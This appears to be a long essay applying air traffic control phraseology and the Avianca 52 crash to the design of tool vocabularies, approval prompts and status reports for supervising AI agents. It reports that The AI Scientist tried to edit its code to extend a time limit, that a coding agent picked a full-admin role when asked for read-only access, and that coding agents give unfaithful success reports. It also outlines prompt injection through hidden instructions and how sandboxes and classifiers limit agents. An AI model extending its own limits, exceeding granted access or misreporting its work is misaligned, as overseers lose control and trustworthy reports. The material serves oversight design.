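Jacksonville's altitude rule no longer matched its traffic. Managers reviewed about 15 hours of flights from January 2018 and found that 29 of 31 northeast-bound aircraft had entered the receiving sectors at odd altitudes. The rule required a call for nearly all of them. In February 2018, the managers reversed the rule for this traffic, making odd altitudes the approved ones.

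The new rule required fewer calls, but it moved the points where aircraft might conflict much closer to the sector boundary. The whistleblower said they were only one or two minutes from it, which left controllers little time to find a solution. All five supervisors the investigators interviewed called the change hazardous or said it introduced risk. The managers had skipped the required safety review, and the investigators recommended that the FAA carry one out immediately and replace the center's management.

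## Handling emergencies and other cases outside the standard

Standard phrases, routes and agreements cover only situations that somebody foresaw. A pilot who smells smoke and can't find the source has to describe the problem in plain language. Under ICAO's rules, pilots and controllers must use standard phraseology wherever it exists for the situation, and may use plain language only where standard phraseology is inadequate. Even then, according to ICAO's *Manual of Radiotelephony* (2007), they should keep plain language clear, concise and unambiguous.

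A pilot can learn the standard phrases by heart and still lack the English to handle a situation they don't cover. ICAO therefore also sets language requirements, which it tightened after the accident described below. Flight International reported that ICAO had defined levels of competence for pilots and controllers. The minimum for international flying is Level 4, "operational". *An amendment for the testing solution*, a text on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, explains that testers have to examine plain language on work-related topics. Testing a candidate's phraseology doesn't show whether their English is adequate, or vice versa.

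### The words that interrupt routine traffic

A few standard words tell the controller that a flight is no longer routine.

| Pilot's call | Meaning | What the controller must do |
|---|---|---|
| "Mayday" | Distress: serious danger, immediate help needed | Treat it as an emergency and give all possible help |
| "Pan-pan" | Urgency: a safety concern, timely help needed | Under FAA rules, treat it as an emergency too |
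| "Minimum fuel" | The aircraft can't accept much further delay | State any expected delay; in the US, also tell the next facility |
| "Mayday fuel" | The aircraft will land with less than its final reserve | Give it priority in the landing order |

In an emergency, pilots begin their first call with "mayday" or "pan-pan", preferably said three times. *Chapter 10. Emergencies*, in the FAA's handbook for controllers, prescribes no specific procedures because emergencies vary too much. Controllers choose whatever action seems most appropriate and stay as close to the normal rules as they can.

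Controllers must also act if they believe an emergency or urgent situation exists, even when the pilot has not used the standard word for it. The FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2014), an earlier edition of the handbook, applied this duty to a controller who was "in doubt". Read literally, the current wording requires more certainty, and a vague message is more likely to leave a controller in doubt than convinced.

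A flight that declares "minimum fuel" should still land with its reserve intact if its clearance doesn't change, according to *ICAO changes for minimum and emergency fuel*, a bulletin from the international pilots' federation, IFALPA. The phrase is easy to mistake for a request to land first. The controller answers "roger" and adds "no delay expected" or the likely delay, according to *new section in the emergency procedures ICAO*, another PPRuNe post.

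If the pilot calculates that the aircraft will land with less than its final reserve, usually 30 minutes of fuel for a jet, the call becomes "mayday, mayday, mayday, fuel". The pilot then requires and expects priority, according to *Fuel Emergencies*, and should report how many minutes of fuel remain. A blocked AI agent would similarly need one signal for a warning and another to demand immediate attention.

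### What Avianca flight 52 told its controllers

On 25 January 1990, a Boeing 707 flying from Medellín, Colombia, to Kennedy airport in New York ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island. Of the 158 people on board, 73 died. This account follows the NTSB's *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991).

The weather was poor, and controllers had put the flight into holding patterns (repeated circuits over a fixed point) three times, for a total of 77 minutes. The captain was flying and spoke limited English, and the first officer made all the radio calls.

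| Time | What the first officer said | What the controllers did |
|---|---|---|
| 20:44 | "I think we need priority" | The en route controller asked how long the flight could hold and which alternate airport it had |
| 20:46 | About five minutes; the alternate had been Boston, "but we can't do it now" because of fuel | A second en route controller telephoned approach control, which agreed to take the flight |
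| 20:47 | Gave approach control his altitude, with no mention of fuel | Approach control handled the flight normally and later turned it in a full circle for spacing |
| 21:23 | Reported that the crew had abandoned the landing | The tower told the flight to climb and turn |
| 21:24 | Confirmed the turn, then added "we're running out of fuel" | The tower said "okay", then sent the flight back to approach control without passing on the remark |
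| 21:25 | Read back an altitude, then said the same about fuel | Approach control asked if a path 15 miles to the northeast was "fine with you and your fuel" |
| 21:26 | "I guess so thank you very much" | Approach control continued with that path |
| 21:32 | Two engines had failed and "we need priority please" | Approach control turned the flight towards the runway |

The most important fact did not reach the controller at the neighbouring position. The second en route controller had been listening to the frequency, but he began his telephone call in the same second that the first officer started to explain about Boston. He later said he had not heard that part. He told approach control that the flight could hold for only five more minutes and asked whether to prepare it for its alternate, but he didn't mention the request for priority.

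His colleague had heard the whole message but did not check what he had passed on. Both thought the crew had five minutes before having to leave for Boston. Once the flight was on its way to Kennedy, they considered the request met, so it looked like an ordinary arrival to approach control.

The crew told one another that the controllers knew about their condition and were giving them priority. After the failed approach, the captain twice told the first officer to declare an emergency. The first officer said he had, but he never used the word "emergency" on the radio, even after two engines had stopped.

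### Whether the fault lay with the crew or the vocabulary

The NTSB named the crew's management of their fuel and their failure to communicate the emergency as the probable cause. It listed inadequate traffic management and the lack of standard, understandable terms for low fuel as contributing factors. Board member Christopher Hart disagreed that terms were lacking. He wrote that pilots already had "mayday" and "emergency", and that this crew had not used them. Controllers told investigators that either word, or "pan, pan, pan", would have brought an immediate response, whereas "priority" required no specific response.

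An emergency call from the holding pattern might well have saved the flight. The holding point was only 39 nautical miles from the airport, but the aircraft took 36 minutes to get from there to the failed landing. It had to pass the airport and turn back to land towards the southwest, but a 60-mile path at 180 knots would have taken only 20 minutes, saving 16. When the engines began to fail, the aircraft was about as far from the runway as it had been 12 minutes before the end of its first attempt, so the saved fuel could have been just enough for a second attempt. The NTSB thought the accident may have been inevitable by the time the captain told the first officer to declare an emergency.

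But the first officer had reasons to think that "priority" was the right word. Boeing's bulletins advised crews with very low fuel to request "priority handling", and Avianca's procedures used the same term. An Avianca captain testified that instructors trained at Boeing came away believing that "priority" and "emergency" meant the same thing to controllers. According to Avianca's route manual, "minimum fuel" did not imply a need for priority, so a crew that wanted priority would hardly have chosen that term.

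The controllers also had information that didn't depend on a special word. The NTSB considered their actions proper given what they had heard, but was concerned that those interviewed attached no significance to the word "priority". Jim Burnett, another board member, voted against adopting the report because he thought it didn't deal adequately with air traffic control. He complained, among other things, that the tower had not passed on the remark about fuel. Colombia's aviation authority argued that approach control should not have accepted a flight it had no room for. A refusal would have left the crew with nowhere to go, and they would probably have had to declare an emergency.

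Helmreich's *Anatomy of a system accident* attributes the crash partly to faults already present in the system. The conflicting meanings of "priority" were one such fault. They explain why the crew at first believed the controllers had understood, but not why the crew failed to check during the next half hour. The crew should have realised from the full circle at 20:54 that they were receiving routine treatment.

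The NTSB's findings on language are harder to reconcile. The agency blamed much of the crew's failure to communicate on limited English and poor knowledge of standard terms, yet found the first officer's English good enough for controllers to understand him. A language requirement might have helped the captain more, because he could not effectively check what the first officer was telling the controllers. *We Need Priority Please* (Cookson, 2015) suggests that culture and stress may have led the first officer to soften the captain's instructions. That would fit "I guess so thank you very much", but it remains a hypothesis. The first officer may simply have thought that "running out of fuel" was clear enough.

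Clearer definitions would at least have removed one source of confusion. The NTSB suggested, for example, that "emergency low fuel" could mean 20 minutes of fuel left. The current "mayday fuel" rule would have required the crew to declare an emergency before leaving the holding pattern. The aircraft had about 46 minutes of fuel when it left, so it would have had to land within 16 minutes to keep a 30-minute reserve.

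### What one exception does to capacity

The Avianca recordings show how much attention even an unrecognised emergency can take. Between 20:44:43 and 20:47:04, the first officer and the en route controller exchanged 12 radio messages. Flights in the FAA's en route recordings averaged 9.6 messages during their whole time on the frequency. The telephone call to approach control also occupied a second controller for about 20 seconds. The Avianca figures come from one flight, and an engine fire or a medical emergency could require far more or far less talk.

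Averages hide the effect of such flights on capacity. Take the earlier example of a sector where an aircraft enters every 100 seconds and needs 60 seconds of attention. Suppose one aircraft in 100 has an emergency and needs 300 seconds instead, spread over ten minutes. The average attention cost rises by only 4 percent:

$$0.99 \times 60 + 0.01 \times 300 = 62.4 \text{ seconds}$$

During those ten minutes, however, the emergency takes half of the controller's time on top of the 60 percent that the other traffic needs. The load reaches 110 percent, so the controller falls a minute behind while the aircraft keep moving.

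Saving time on routine traffic gives controllers more time for emergencies only if managers don't fill all of it with more traffic. If standard procedures cut the time needed for each routine aircraft to 45 seconds, the controller would be busy 45 percent of the time in normal traffic and 95 percent during the emergency. But if managers used the time saved to admit an aircraft every 75 seconds, the normal load would return to 60 percent, and the same emergency would again overload the controller, with eight aircraft arriving in ten minutes rather than six.

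### Moving the other traffic

In an emergency, it usually makes sense for the controller to keep the aircraft in trouble and transfer the others. Under FAA rules, a controller in contact with an aircraft in distress handles the emergency, and transfers it to another facility only if that will improve the handling. For military fighters, controllers should also avoid frequency changes, because the pilot needs full attention to control the aircraft.

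A colleague can take over some of the work, as the second en route controller did by making the telephone call. Controllers can also hold arriving aircraft in the sectors before theirs. If two controllers agree that one will accept an aircraft at fixed intervals, they don't have to discuss each flight. But holding burns fuel. The delays that protected New York's controllers from too many arrivals used up the fuel Avianca 52 needed to reach Boston.

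Traffic managers can avoid this by keeping flights on the ground, if they act early enough. For Kennedy that day, the FAA set a rate of 33 arrivals an hour, although a specialist at New York approach had thought the rate should be about 28. According to the airport's performance standards, the runway that stayed in use could take 23 an hour in bad weather, though officials said airports normally accepted more than the standards. At 23 landings an hour, each hour of arrivals at the planned rate would leave ten more aircraft waiting, and landing those ten would take another 26 minutes.

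By 16:00, visibility was too poor for landings on the second runway, and crews were abandoning approaches to the first. About 38 flights from the areas of the two nearest en route centers were still on the ground, as were more than 100 nationwide. The NTSB concluded that the FAA stopped departures too late, for too short a time and from too few areas. Many of the long-distance flights were already in the air. Managers needed to act before controllers ran out of room, as they do when storms close the published routes.

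### When routine exchanges hide a misunderstanding

Critics of rigid phraseology argue that correct exchanges can convince both sides that they understand each other when they don't. For half an hour after Avianca 52 left the holding pattern, the first officer correctly read back headings and altitudes to controllers who didn't know the plane was low on fuel. When he finally mentioned fuel, it was at the end of a reply about a turn or an altitude, after the controller had already heard the answer he was waiting for.

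IATA's *Pilots/Air Traffic Controllers Phraseology Study* (2011) warns that a misunderstanding can become dangerous without anyone involved noticing. Cushing (1995) used incident reports and recordings to illustrate how fluent English speakers can misunderstand messages that seem clear to the sender. Such cases show that these misunderstandings happen, but not how often they happen or whether fixed wording makes them worse.

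Defenders can reply that plain language stands out more when everything else follows a standard form. SKYbrary's *Standard Phraseology* (2026) says that standard phrases help controllers detect readback errors quickly, though this is professional guidance rather than a measurement. The Avianca recordings give the argument some support. When the first officer first asked for priority, the controller immediately asked two questions, and the flight left the holding pattern within about two and a half minutes. His later remarks about fuel, which he added to routine replies, had much less effect.

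A single accident can't settle the argument, because nobody knows whether the controllers would have noticed the fuel problem sooner in looser conversation. The crash is better evidence against vague plain language than against phraseology, since "priority" and "running out of fuel" were not the standard terms for low fuel. Afterwards, the FAA had every facility brief its controllers on the need to ask about unclear messages that might indicate an emergency. The approach controller had asked about fuel, but in a way that invited a polite yes. Asking how many minutes of fuel were left would have made it harder to give a vague answer.

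## Defining a fixed set of instructions and actions for AI agents

Standard phraseology depends on people keeping to it, because a radio will carry any words. Software can enforce a fixed set of actions. If an AI agent can act only through the tools its designers gave it, it cannot take any other action, whatever it writes. An action vocabulary is a closed list of permitted actions, each with a name, defined fields and a defined effect. The supervisor can have a matching list of instructions, so that both sides know what a task allows.

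### Building the list

The designer can start by counting how often each action appears in records of past tasks. A short list may cover much of what the agents need to do, as it does in approach control, where controllers mostly transmit headings, speeds and altitudes.

The designer then gives each recurring action a name with only one meaning. Each of the action's fields accepts only one type of value, such as a date or one of three named options. The designer also limits where and how often the agent can use the action, and writes down its effect, including whether anyone can undo it. The effect is the easiest part to leave vague. For example, "Clean up the old files" could mean archiving them or deleting them.

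The table gives an invented vocabulary for an agent that maintains a company's billing software. A branch is a separate working copy of the code. A pull request is a request for colleagues to review a change before someone merges it into the main code.

| Action | Fields | Limits | Effect | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read file | file name | billing code only, no passwords | none | standing |
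| Edit file | file name, new text | the agent's own branch | changes the working copy | standing |
| Run tests | "billing" or "all" | 20 minutes, no internet | uses computer time | standing |
| Open pull request | branch, bug number, summary | one per task | asks colleagues for a review | standing, supervisor informed |
| Merge | pull request number | all tests passed | changes the main code | approval each time |
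| Correct invoice date | invoice number, old date, new date | one invoice at a time | changes a customer's record | approval each time |
| Request another action | effect wanted, reason, what it would change | none | none until the supervisor answers | standing |

Standing permission lets the agent act without asking, much as a letter of agreement lets controllers hand over an aircraft without a call. It suits actions that are easy to undo, affect nobody outside the task, and have limits that software can enforce. Deleting an invoice is not on the agent's list of actions. The designer should also deny the agent's account the right to delete invoices, because a written instruction works only if the agent follows it.

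Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, divides permission more finely, into seven levels of authority.

| Level | What the subordinate may do |
|---|---|
| Full | Decide and act without reporting |
| Inform | Decide and act, but report it |
| Override | Act unless the supervisor steps in |
| Approval | Plan, then wait for consent |
| Recommend | Suggest a plan; the supervisor decides who carries it out |
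| Monitor | Comment on the supervisor's own plan |
| None | Nothing |

The levels can differ within one task. In Miller's example of a drone sent to photograph a target, the software might need approval to launch the drone but have full authority over the flight to the target. The override level needs the most care when one person supervises several agents, because it works only if the supervisor is watching at the right moment. If the supervisor is busy, the software may in effect have full authority.

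The last action in the table is for anything the designer did not foresee. It allows plain language, but only in fields that require the agent to state what it wants to change. A record of these requests also shows where the list is wrong. If agents keep asking for the same thing, the designer should add it, just as Jacksonville's managers should have noticed sooner that nearly all northeast-bound flights needed an exception to the altitude rule.

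### One task from instruction to approval

Suppose customers in Sydney complain that their invoices carry the previous day's date. A supervisor might write "sort out the invoice dates for Australia", which could mean changing how the dates appear, changing the stored records, or both. With a fixed instruction, the supervisor fills in five fields:

- Task: fix bug
- Report: 482
- Service: billing
- Limit: change no stored data
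- Stop at: pull request

Before changing anything, the agent restates the task, including the limit and the stopping point. It then gives its plan, which includes the suspected cause (the invoice page uses London time), the file it will edit, and a test that should fail now and pass after the edit. The test checks that an invoice issued at 8 a.m. in Sydney shows that day's date.

The supervisor can check the repeated fields as quickly as a controller checks a readback, but the agent could have copied them without using them. The cause, the file and the test are better evidence of understanding, because the supervisor did not supply them. A pilot asked to name the first point on a departure route would give similar evidence.

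Once the supervisor accepts the plan, the agent reads, edits and tests under standing permission. Suppose it finds that an older version of the software stored the wrong date on 12 invoices. "Correct invoice date" is on the list, but it is outside this task's limit. The agent opens its pull request as planned and sends a separate request naming the 12 invoices. The supervisor might forward the invoice request to the accounts department, since the dates could affect tax. After a colleague has reviewed the code, the supervisor approves the merge.

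The supervisor has given one instruction, checked one plan, answered one request and approved one merge. If the agent had needed consent for each of 40 edits and commands, at five seconds each, supervision would have taken more than three minutes longer and interrupted the supervisor 40 more times.

Accepting the plan does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) call the difference between what a person asks for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". They describe tests of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. An agent can restate a 20-minute limit correctly and still do this. The limit on "run tests" therefore has to be set in software that the agent cannot edit,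 and the evidence that the bug is gone should come from the test results.

### What existing tool definitions provide

Developers can use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard for connecting AI models to tools, instead of building all of this themselves. Under MCP's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification, each tool has a name, a description and an input schema, which formally defines its input fields. The program that offers the tools, called a server, must check the inputs and control access. It can show users only the tools they have permission to call, which is one way to exclude an action. If a request is missing information, the server can reply with a short form asking for it.

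The standard recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It also lets each server define and name its own tools, so two servers may both offer a tool called "search". An agent connected to both could search the public web when it should have searched company records. The specification suggests adding a prefix to identify the server, but warns against relying on the server's own name, because two servers can have the same name. A unique prefix would avoid the kind of confusion that arose between the point HURCN and the HURCN TWO departure.

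Servers can also attach four labels to a tool. A post by Model Context Protocol (2026) gives each label's default value and examples of how the agent's software might use the labels.

| Question the label answers | Assumed if missing | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool only read? | No | Skip the approval prompt if yes |
| Can it destroy something? | Yes | Show a warning first |
| Is it safe to repeat? | No | Retry after a failure if yes |
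| Does it reach outside systems? | Yes | Treat what comes back with suspicion |

These cautious assumptions help only if the agent's software acts on them, and practice varies. The labels may also be false, because a server can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. A designer should therefore grant standing permission based on a label only if the server is trustworthy.

Even accurate labels describe one tool at a time, but some risks come from combining tools. An agent that can read private data, read text from outside sources and send messages out can be tricked into leaking the data by instructions hidden in a web page or a calendar entry. A vocabulary that gives "send message" one permanent permission would not prevent this. The designer could let the agent send messages freely until it has read text from outside sources, and require approval from then on.

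Schemas catch errors of form. The specification's example is a travel tool that rejects a departure date in the past, much as a controller would reject a heading of 420 degrees. But a valid request can still be wrong. If the traveller wanted to leave on 21 March and the agent entered 12 March, the tool would accept the date as long as it was still in the future.

A more serious case comes from inside Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to set up read-only access to billing but chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automatic check that compared the action with the request stopped it. A schema that accepted any existing role would have allowed the action. A field that accepted only read-only roles would have stopped it, but someone would have had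 to think of that limit in advance.

A required format, which some developers enforce as the model writes, might also make the model less accurate. A language model writes from beginning to end, so a form that starts with the action can commit the model to a choice before it has worked through the problem. Letting the model reason in ordinary text before filling in the form avoids this. Whether strict formats reduce accuracy in other ways is disputed, and the answer probably varies with the model and the task. A designer can test a particular agent by running the same tasks with and without the form.

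### What went wrong with earlier agent languages

Researchers tried to standardise messages between software agents long before language models could use tools. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) grew out of an American military research programme. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents later proposed its own language, FIPA-ACL. Both separate a message's type, which comes from a fixed set, from its content, which can be almost anything. For example, an agent might "inform" another that a door is open, or "request" that the other agent open it.

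Munindar Singh, a computer scientist, objected that the meaning of these types rested on mental states that nobody could check. Under the rules that FIPA-ACL largely adopted, one agent could inform another of a statement only if it believed the statement and thought the other did not yet believe it. A program may have no identifiable beliefs, so an outside observer could not tell whether it had broken the rule. The rule also forbade some useful messages. Two agents that had just agreed on a price could not confirm it by saying "so the price is five dollars", because each knew that the other already believed it.

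Singh wanted the meaning to rest on public conventions instead. A person who makes the winning bid at an auction owes the money, whatever he or she privately intended. The same principle suits an action vocabulary, because its terms can be defined so that nobody needs to know what the agent believes. "Task accepted" can mean that the agent's software has recorded the limits and will enforce them, and "bug fixed" can mean that a named test now passes.

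In their slides *Agent Communication*, Chopra and Singh (2012) argue that applications differ so much that a broad message type such as "inform" seldom has exactly the right meaning, so developers add their own meanings and leave them undocumented. Chopra and Singh recommend giving up the universal set and defining message types for each application. Labrou, Finin and Peng, who compared the two languages, thought that arguments over formal meaning had drawn attention away from practical issues that mattered just as much for building robust systems.

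Their concern is fair, but Chopra and Singh's advice fits the billing example better. "Correct invoice date" is useless outside a billing department, but its narrow meaning makes it quick to check. MCP similarly standardises how a program describes and calls a tool, while leaving the tools themselves to each developer. But the descriptions are free text, so the old problem can return if a developer leaves out what a tool really does.

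### Calling a whole plan by name

With only a list of small actions, the supervisor still has to specify a lot. Miller and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman proposed borrowing from team sports, where a captain calls a play by name and the players know their parts. In *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (2002), Miller, Funk and colleagues applied the idea to people controlling teams of drones. A play sets a goal and the range of acceptable ways to reach it, which makes it the counterpart of a published route.

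In Miller's drone example, the play is "Overfly target". The operator can call it by name and let the software choose an aircraft and a path. The operator can also give the order in parts, such as "achieve airborne" followed by "fly to target", or specify each point along the way. In the billing example, "fix bug" works like a play and "edit file" works like one of its steps.

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested the idea in three experiments with RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Each participant supervised a team of up to eight robots against an opposing team of the same size. Depending on the experiment, participants could call automated plays, steer robots by setting points on the map, or do both.

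| Experiment | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use of the play-calling interface against an opponent that attacked or defended unpredictably | More missions succeeded, and they took less time |
| 2 | Plays, manual control, or a free choice between them | Performance was better with the free choice, but participants felt a slightly higher workload |
| 3 | Eight interfaces, which differed in how detailed the commands were and whether a play could go to one robot or several | Flexible interfaces did better with four robots, but not with eight |

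The results support giving a supervisor both plays and individual actions, at least for small teams. In the second experiment, performance was worse with plays alone than with plays combined with manual control, so a vocabulary that offers only whole plans could reduce performance.

The third experiment compared flexible interfaces with restricted ones, so it shows that having a choice between kinds of command stopped helping at eight robots, not that plays stopped working. Participants with eight robots may have had no time to use the choice, but this is a guess. RoboFlag also differs from office work, because its robots had few possible moves and everyone could see where they were. A coding agent can do far more, and most of what it does is invisible unless someone opens the files.

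### What people do with approval prompts

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic later found that users approved 97 percent of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 percent of the individual requests.

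That contrast suggests people examine plans more closely, though users may have rejected a plan because they wanted a different approach rather than because it was dangerous. The contrast still supports putting the main check at the plan, where users have more to disagree with and only one decision to make.

Anthropic also ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers blocked about 17 percent of these commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

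Developers might be more careful with their own code than these testers, who had none to lose. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest from the start, in which case fatigue explains less of the fall. Anthropic ran the study while promoting an automatic alternative to the prompts. Even so, real developers would have to be several times as attentive as the testers for such prompts to offer much protection.

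Tower controllers on Cardosi's tapes did considerably better, missing seven of 19 wrong readbacks. Much of the gap may arise because a controller already knows the right answer and only has to compare the readback with it, whereas a person looking at a shell command has to work out what it would do and then decide whether the task needs it. "Merge pull request 91" is closer to a readback, because the supervisor can compare it with a plan. It is plausible that narrow actions like this are easier to check, but Anthropic's study did not test them, so the advantage is unmeasured.

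An agent's good record can make its mistakes harder to catch. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe a simulated battle in which participants decided which friendly unit should engage which enemy. Some received only information, such as distances between units, while others received recommendations. Wrong recommendations sharply reduced participants' accuracy, but errors in the information did not. Wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more when the software was right 80 percent of the time than when it was right 60 percent.

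An approval prompt is a recommendation from a system that is usually right, so it encourages the same mistake. A designer can make the prompt less like a recommendation and more like plain information by stating the action's effect: "This changes the date on 12 invoices, and the customers will receive new copies." A supervisor who approves without thinking then at least has to ignore a statement of what will happen.

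Having agents ask for approval less often should also help. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who usually runs three or four sessions under standing permission and checks on them when needed. He goes back to approving each step when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. This is a vendor's account of one satisfied customer, but treating the two kinds of work differently is sensible, because mistakes in his own working copy are easier to undo than comments other people have read.

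### Broad commands and gaps in the list

Any closed list will eventually lack something a task needs. If requests for exceptions take too long, people will add a broad action that covers everything. The MCP specification contains an example of such an action, a tool called "execute_sql" with two text fields, one for a region and one for a database query. The second field accepts a query that looks up one invoice or one that deletes every invoice. A supervisor who sees the tool's name knows which tool the agent is using, but almost nothing about the effect.

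Users of Claude Code have made the same choice for themselves. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of its command-line version had written a rule to let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent allowed programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one too broad to limit much. Narrow lists are evidently tedious to maintain when each developer has to write their own.

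Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, lets agents propose any command and uses a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to judge whether each one is safe. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the study, or 89 percent. The testers had blocked six of the 116 it allowed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6 percent.

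This is a serious argument against building a closed list, since the classifier needs no list of foreseen actions and doesn't tire. But Anthropic does not give the share of harmless commands that the classifier blocked in the same sessions. This makes the 89 percent harder to interpret, because a program that blocked everything would score 100 percent. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10 percent of sessions included a refusal, but nobody has reported how many of those refusals were correct. The classifier also missed about one dangerous command in nine, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

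Another option is a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents the agent from doing damage outside it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A closed list has the same drawback.

A designer can reduce that work by applying the list only to actions that reach outside the sandbox. The agent could run any command inside an isolated copy of the billing software, since the worst result would be a ruined copy. Reading customer records, opening a pull request and correcting an invoice would all reach outside the sandbox, so each would need a named action with limits. The list would then be short enough to maintain, and the supervisor would see only requests that would affect someone else. This works only if the sandbox stays isolated, so the agent must not be able to change the sandbox's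 settings.

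## Defining a standard status report for AI agents

Once an agent has started work, its supervisor needs to know whether it is still on the approved plan and whether it needs anything. Suppose the agent in the invoice example has fixed the display bug and found the 12 invoices with wrong stored dates. In its own words, it might write:

> Good progress on the invoice dates! The problem was a time zone setting, which is now fixed, and the tests are looking good. I also noticed that some older invoices may be affected, so someone might want to take a look at those before the statements go out.

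The supervisor has to read to the end to find the request, and still doesn't know how many invoices are wrong, when the statements go out or which tests the agent ran. A status report puts the same information in fixed fields.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Fix bug 482, billing |
| State | Ready for review |
| Departure from plan | None |
| Decision needed | Correct the stored dates on 12 invoices (list attached)? Yes, no, or forward to accounts |
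| Deadline | Thursday 17:00, when statements go out; with no answer, the dates stay as they are |
| Evidence | Version 7c2: the Sydney date test failed before the edit and passes now; all 212 billing tests pass. Not checked: the live site |

A supervisor with eight of these reports can sort them by deadline and ignore any that have no departure and no decision. Software can also compare the version in the evidence field with the version in the pull request. If the reports were written as prose, somebody would have to read all eight first.

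The task field can be short because the supervisor can use the bug number to look up the plan and limits they have already accepted, much as a controller's coded data block relies on a shared flight plan. In the departure field, the agent has to write "none" when there is nothing to report, because a blank could mean that it skipped the field. The deadline needs a default action beside it so that the supervisor knows what the agent will do once the deadline passes.

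The evidence field is the hardest to fill in well. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an agent claiming success state the version concerned, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and anything still unchecked. In one case, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the next attempt. The paper's suggested rewrite of the agent's claim keeps the test result but adds that nobody has yet checked startup in the real program.

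### What "working" and "completed" leave out

Software that passes tasks between agents already has standard states. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for passing these tasks. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. It now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, and more than 150 organisations support it. The meanings of the states below follow Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page for developers.

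| State | Meaning | What the supervisor still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The system has acknowledged the task | When work will start |
| Working | The agent is processing the task | Whether it is on plan, repeating a failed step or close to a limit |
| Input required | The agent needs more information from the user | How long the question can wait |
| Completed | The task has finished successfully | Who or what checked the result |
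| Failed | The task has finished with an error | What the agent changed before it failed |
| Canceled | A cancellation ended the task early | Whether half-finished changes remain |
| Rejected | The agent has decided not to do the task | Whether a different instruction would work |

Two further states cover missing authorization and an unknown condition. HexDocs' *A2A.Task.Status*, the documentation for a software library that implements the protocol, describes a status as a state, a time and an optional message. The missing details can only go in the message, so one developer could put all six fields there while another could leave it empty.

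"Completed" is also a terminal state. In the Model Context Protocol, which has similar task states, a task in a terminal state can't move to another state. An agent that marks its own work as completed may therefore close the task before anyone has reviewed the work. It would be safer to let the agent go no further than "ready for review" and to reserve "completed" for work that has passed a check.

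The coding agent Claude Code sends events rather than states. *Agents Need Supervision Surfaces*, a developer's blog post, lists events for a tool call about to start, a tool that has failed, a request for permission, and a "Stop" when Claude finishes responding. A supervisor can't tell from "Stop" alone whether the agent has finished the task, given up or ended with a question.

The post proposes seven states for a supervisor's screen: planning, acting, waiting, verifying, repairing, ready for review and blocked. This divides "working" into four states, so a supervisor could notice that an agent has spent an hour repairing the same failed check. It is one practitioner's design, and the post reports no test of it.

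### When an agent should report

An agent could report at fixed intervals, whenever its state changes, or only when it departs from the plan. Fixed intervals take the most attention. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an average adult reading speed of 238 words a minute. At that speed, a supervisor whose eight agents each send 60 words every ten minutes would spend about 12 minutes of every hour reading updates, most of which require no action.

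Reporting only when the state changes requires less communication, but an agent can go badly wrong while its state is still "working". Reporting only deviations from what was expected requires even less, and controllers treat flights that match their letter of agreement this way. However, it relies on the agent to notice its own deviations and admit them.

Silence is also ambiguous, because an agent that sends nothing may be on plan, may have crashed, or may be waiting for an answer to a question that nobody saw. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who ran several coding agents at once, and found that the developers missed both stalled agents and requests for input. *The Control Room for Agentic AI*, an article from the Swedish research institute RISE, quotes a researcher with seven agent terminals open. His colleague calls this a very poor interface because it doesn't show what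 each agent is doing or how far it has got.

A controller can go ten minutes without talking to a pilot because the radar keeps updating the aircraft's position. An agent's equivalent is a heartbeat, a signal sent every minute or so to show that a program is still running. It has to come from the software that runs the agent, since a crashed agent can't report the crash. If that software sends a heartbeat every minute and an alarm sounds after three are missed, the supervisor will learn of a crash in about three minutes.

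An agent that reruns the same failing test all night still sends every heartbeat signal on time. The signal should therefore also include measurements that software can compare with limits, such as time and money spent, files changed outside the plan, and time since a test result last changed. The supervisor can ignore these numbers until one crosses its limit.

A designer can then keep detailed records without making anyone read them. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* describes a stream of updates that continues until the task finishes or is interrupted, and software can store all of it. Only a departure, a crossed limit, a missing heartbeat or a decision with a close deadline would interrupt the supervisor, and everything else could wait in a sorted list.

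### How often agents claim work they have not done

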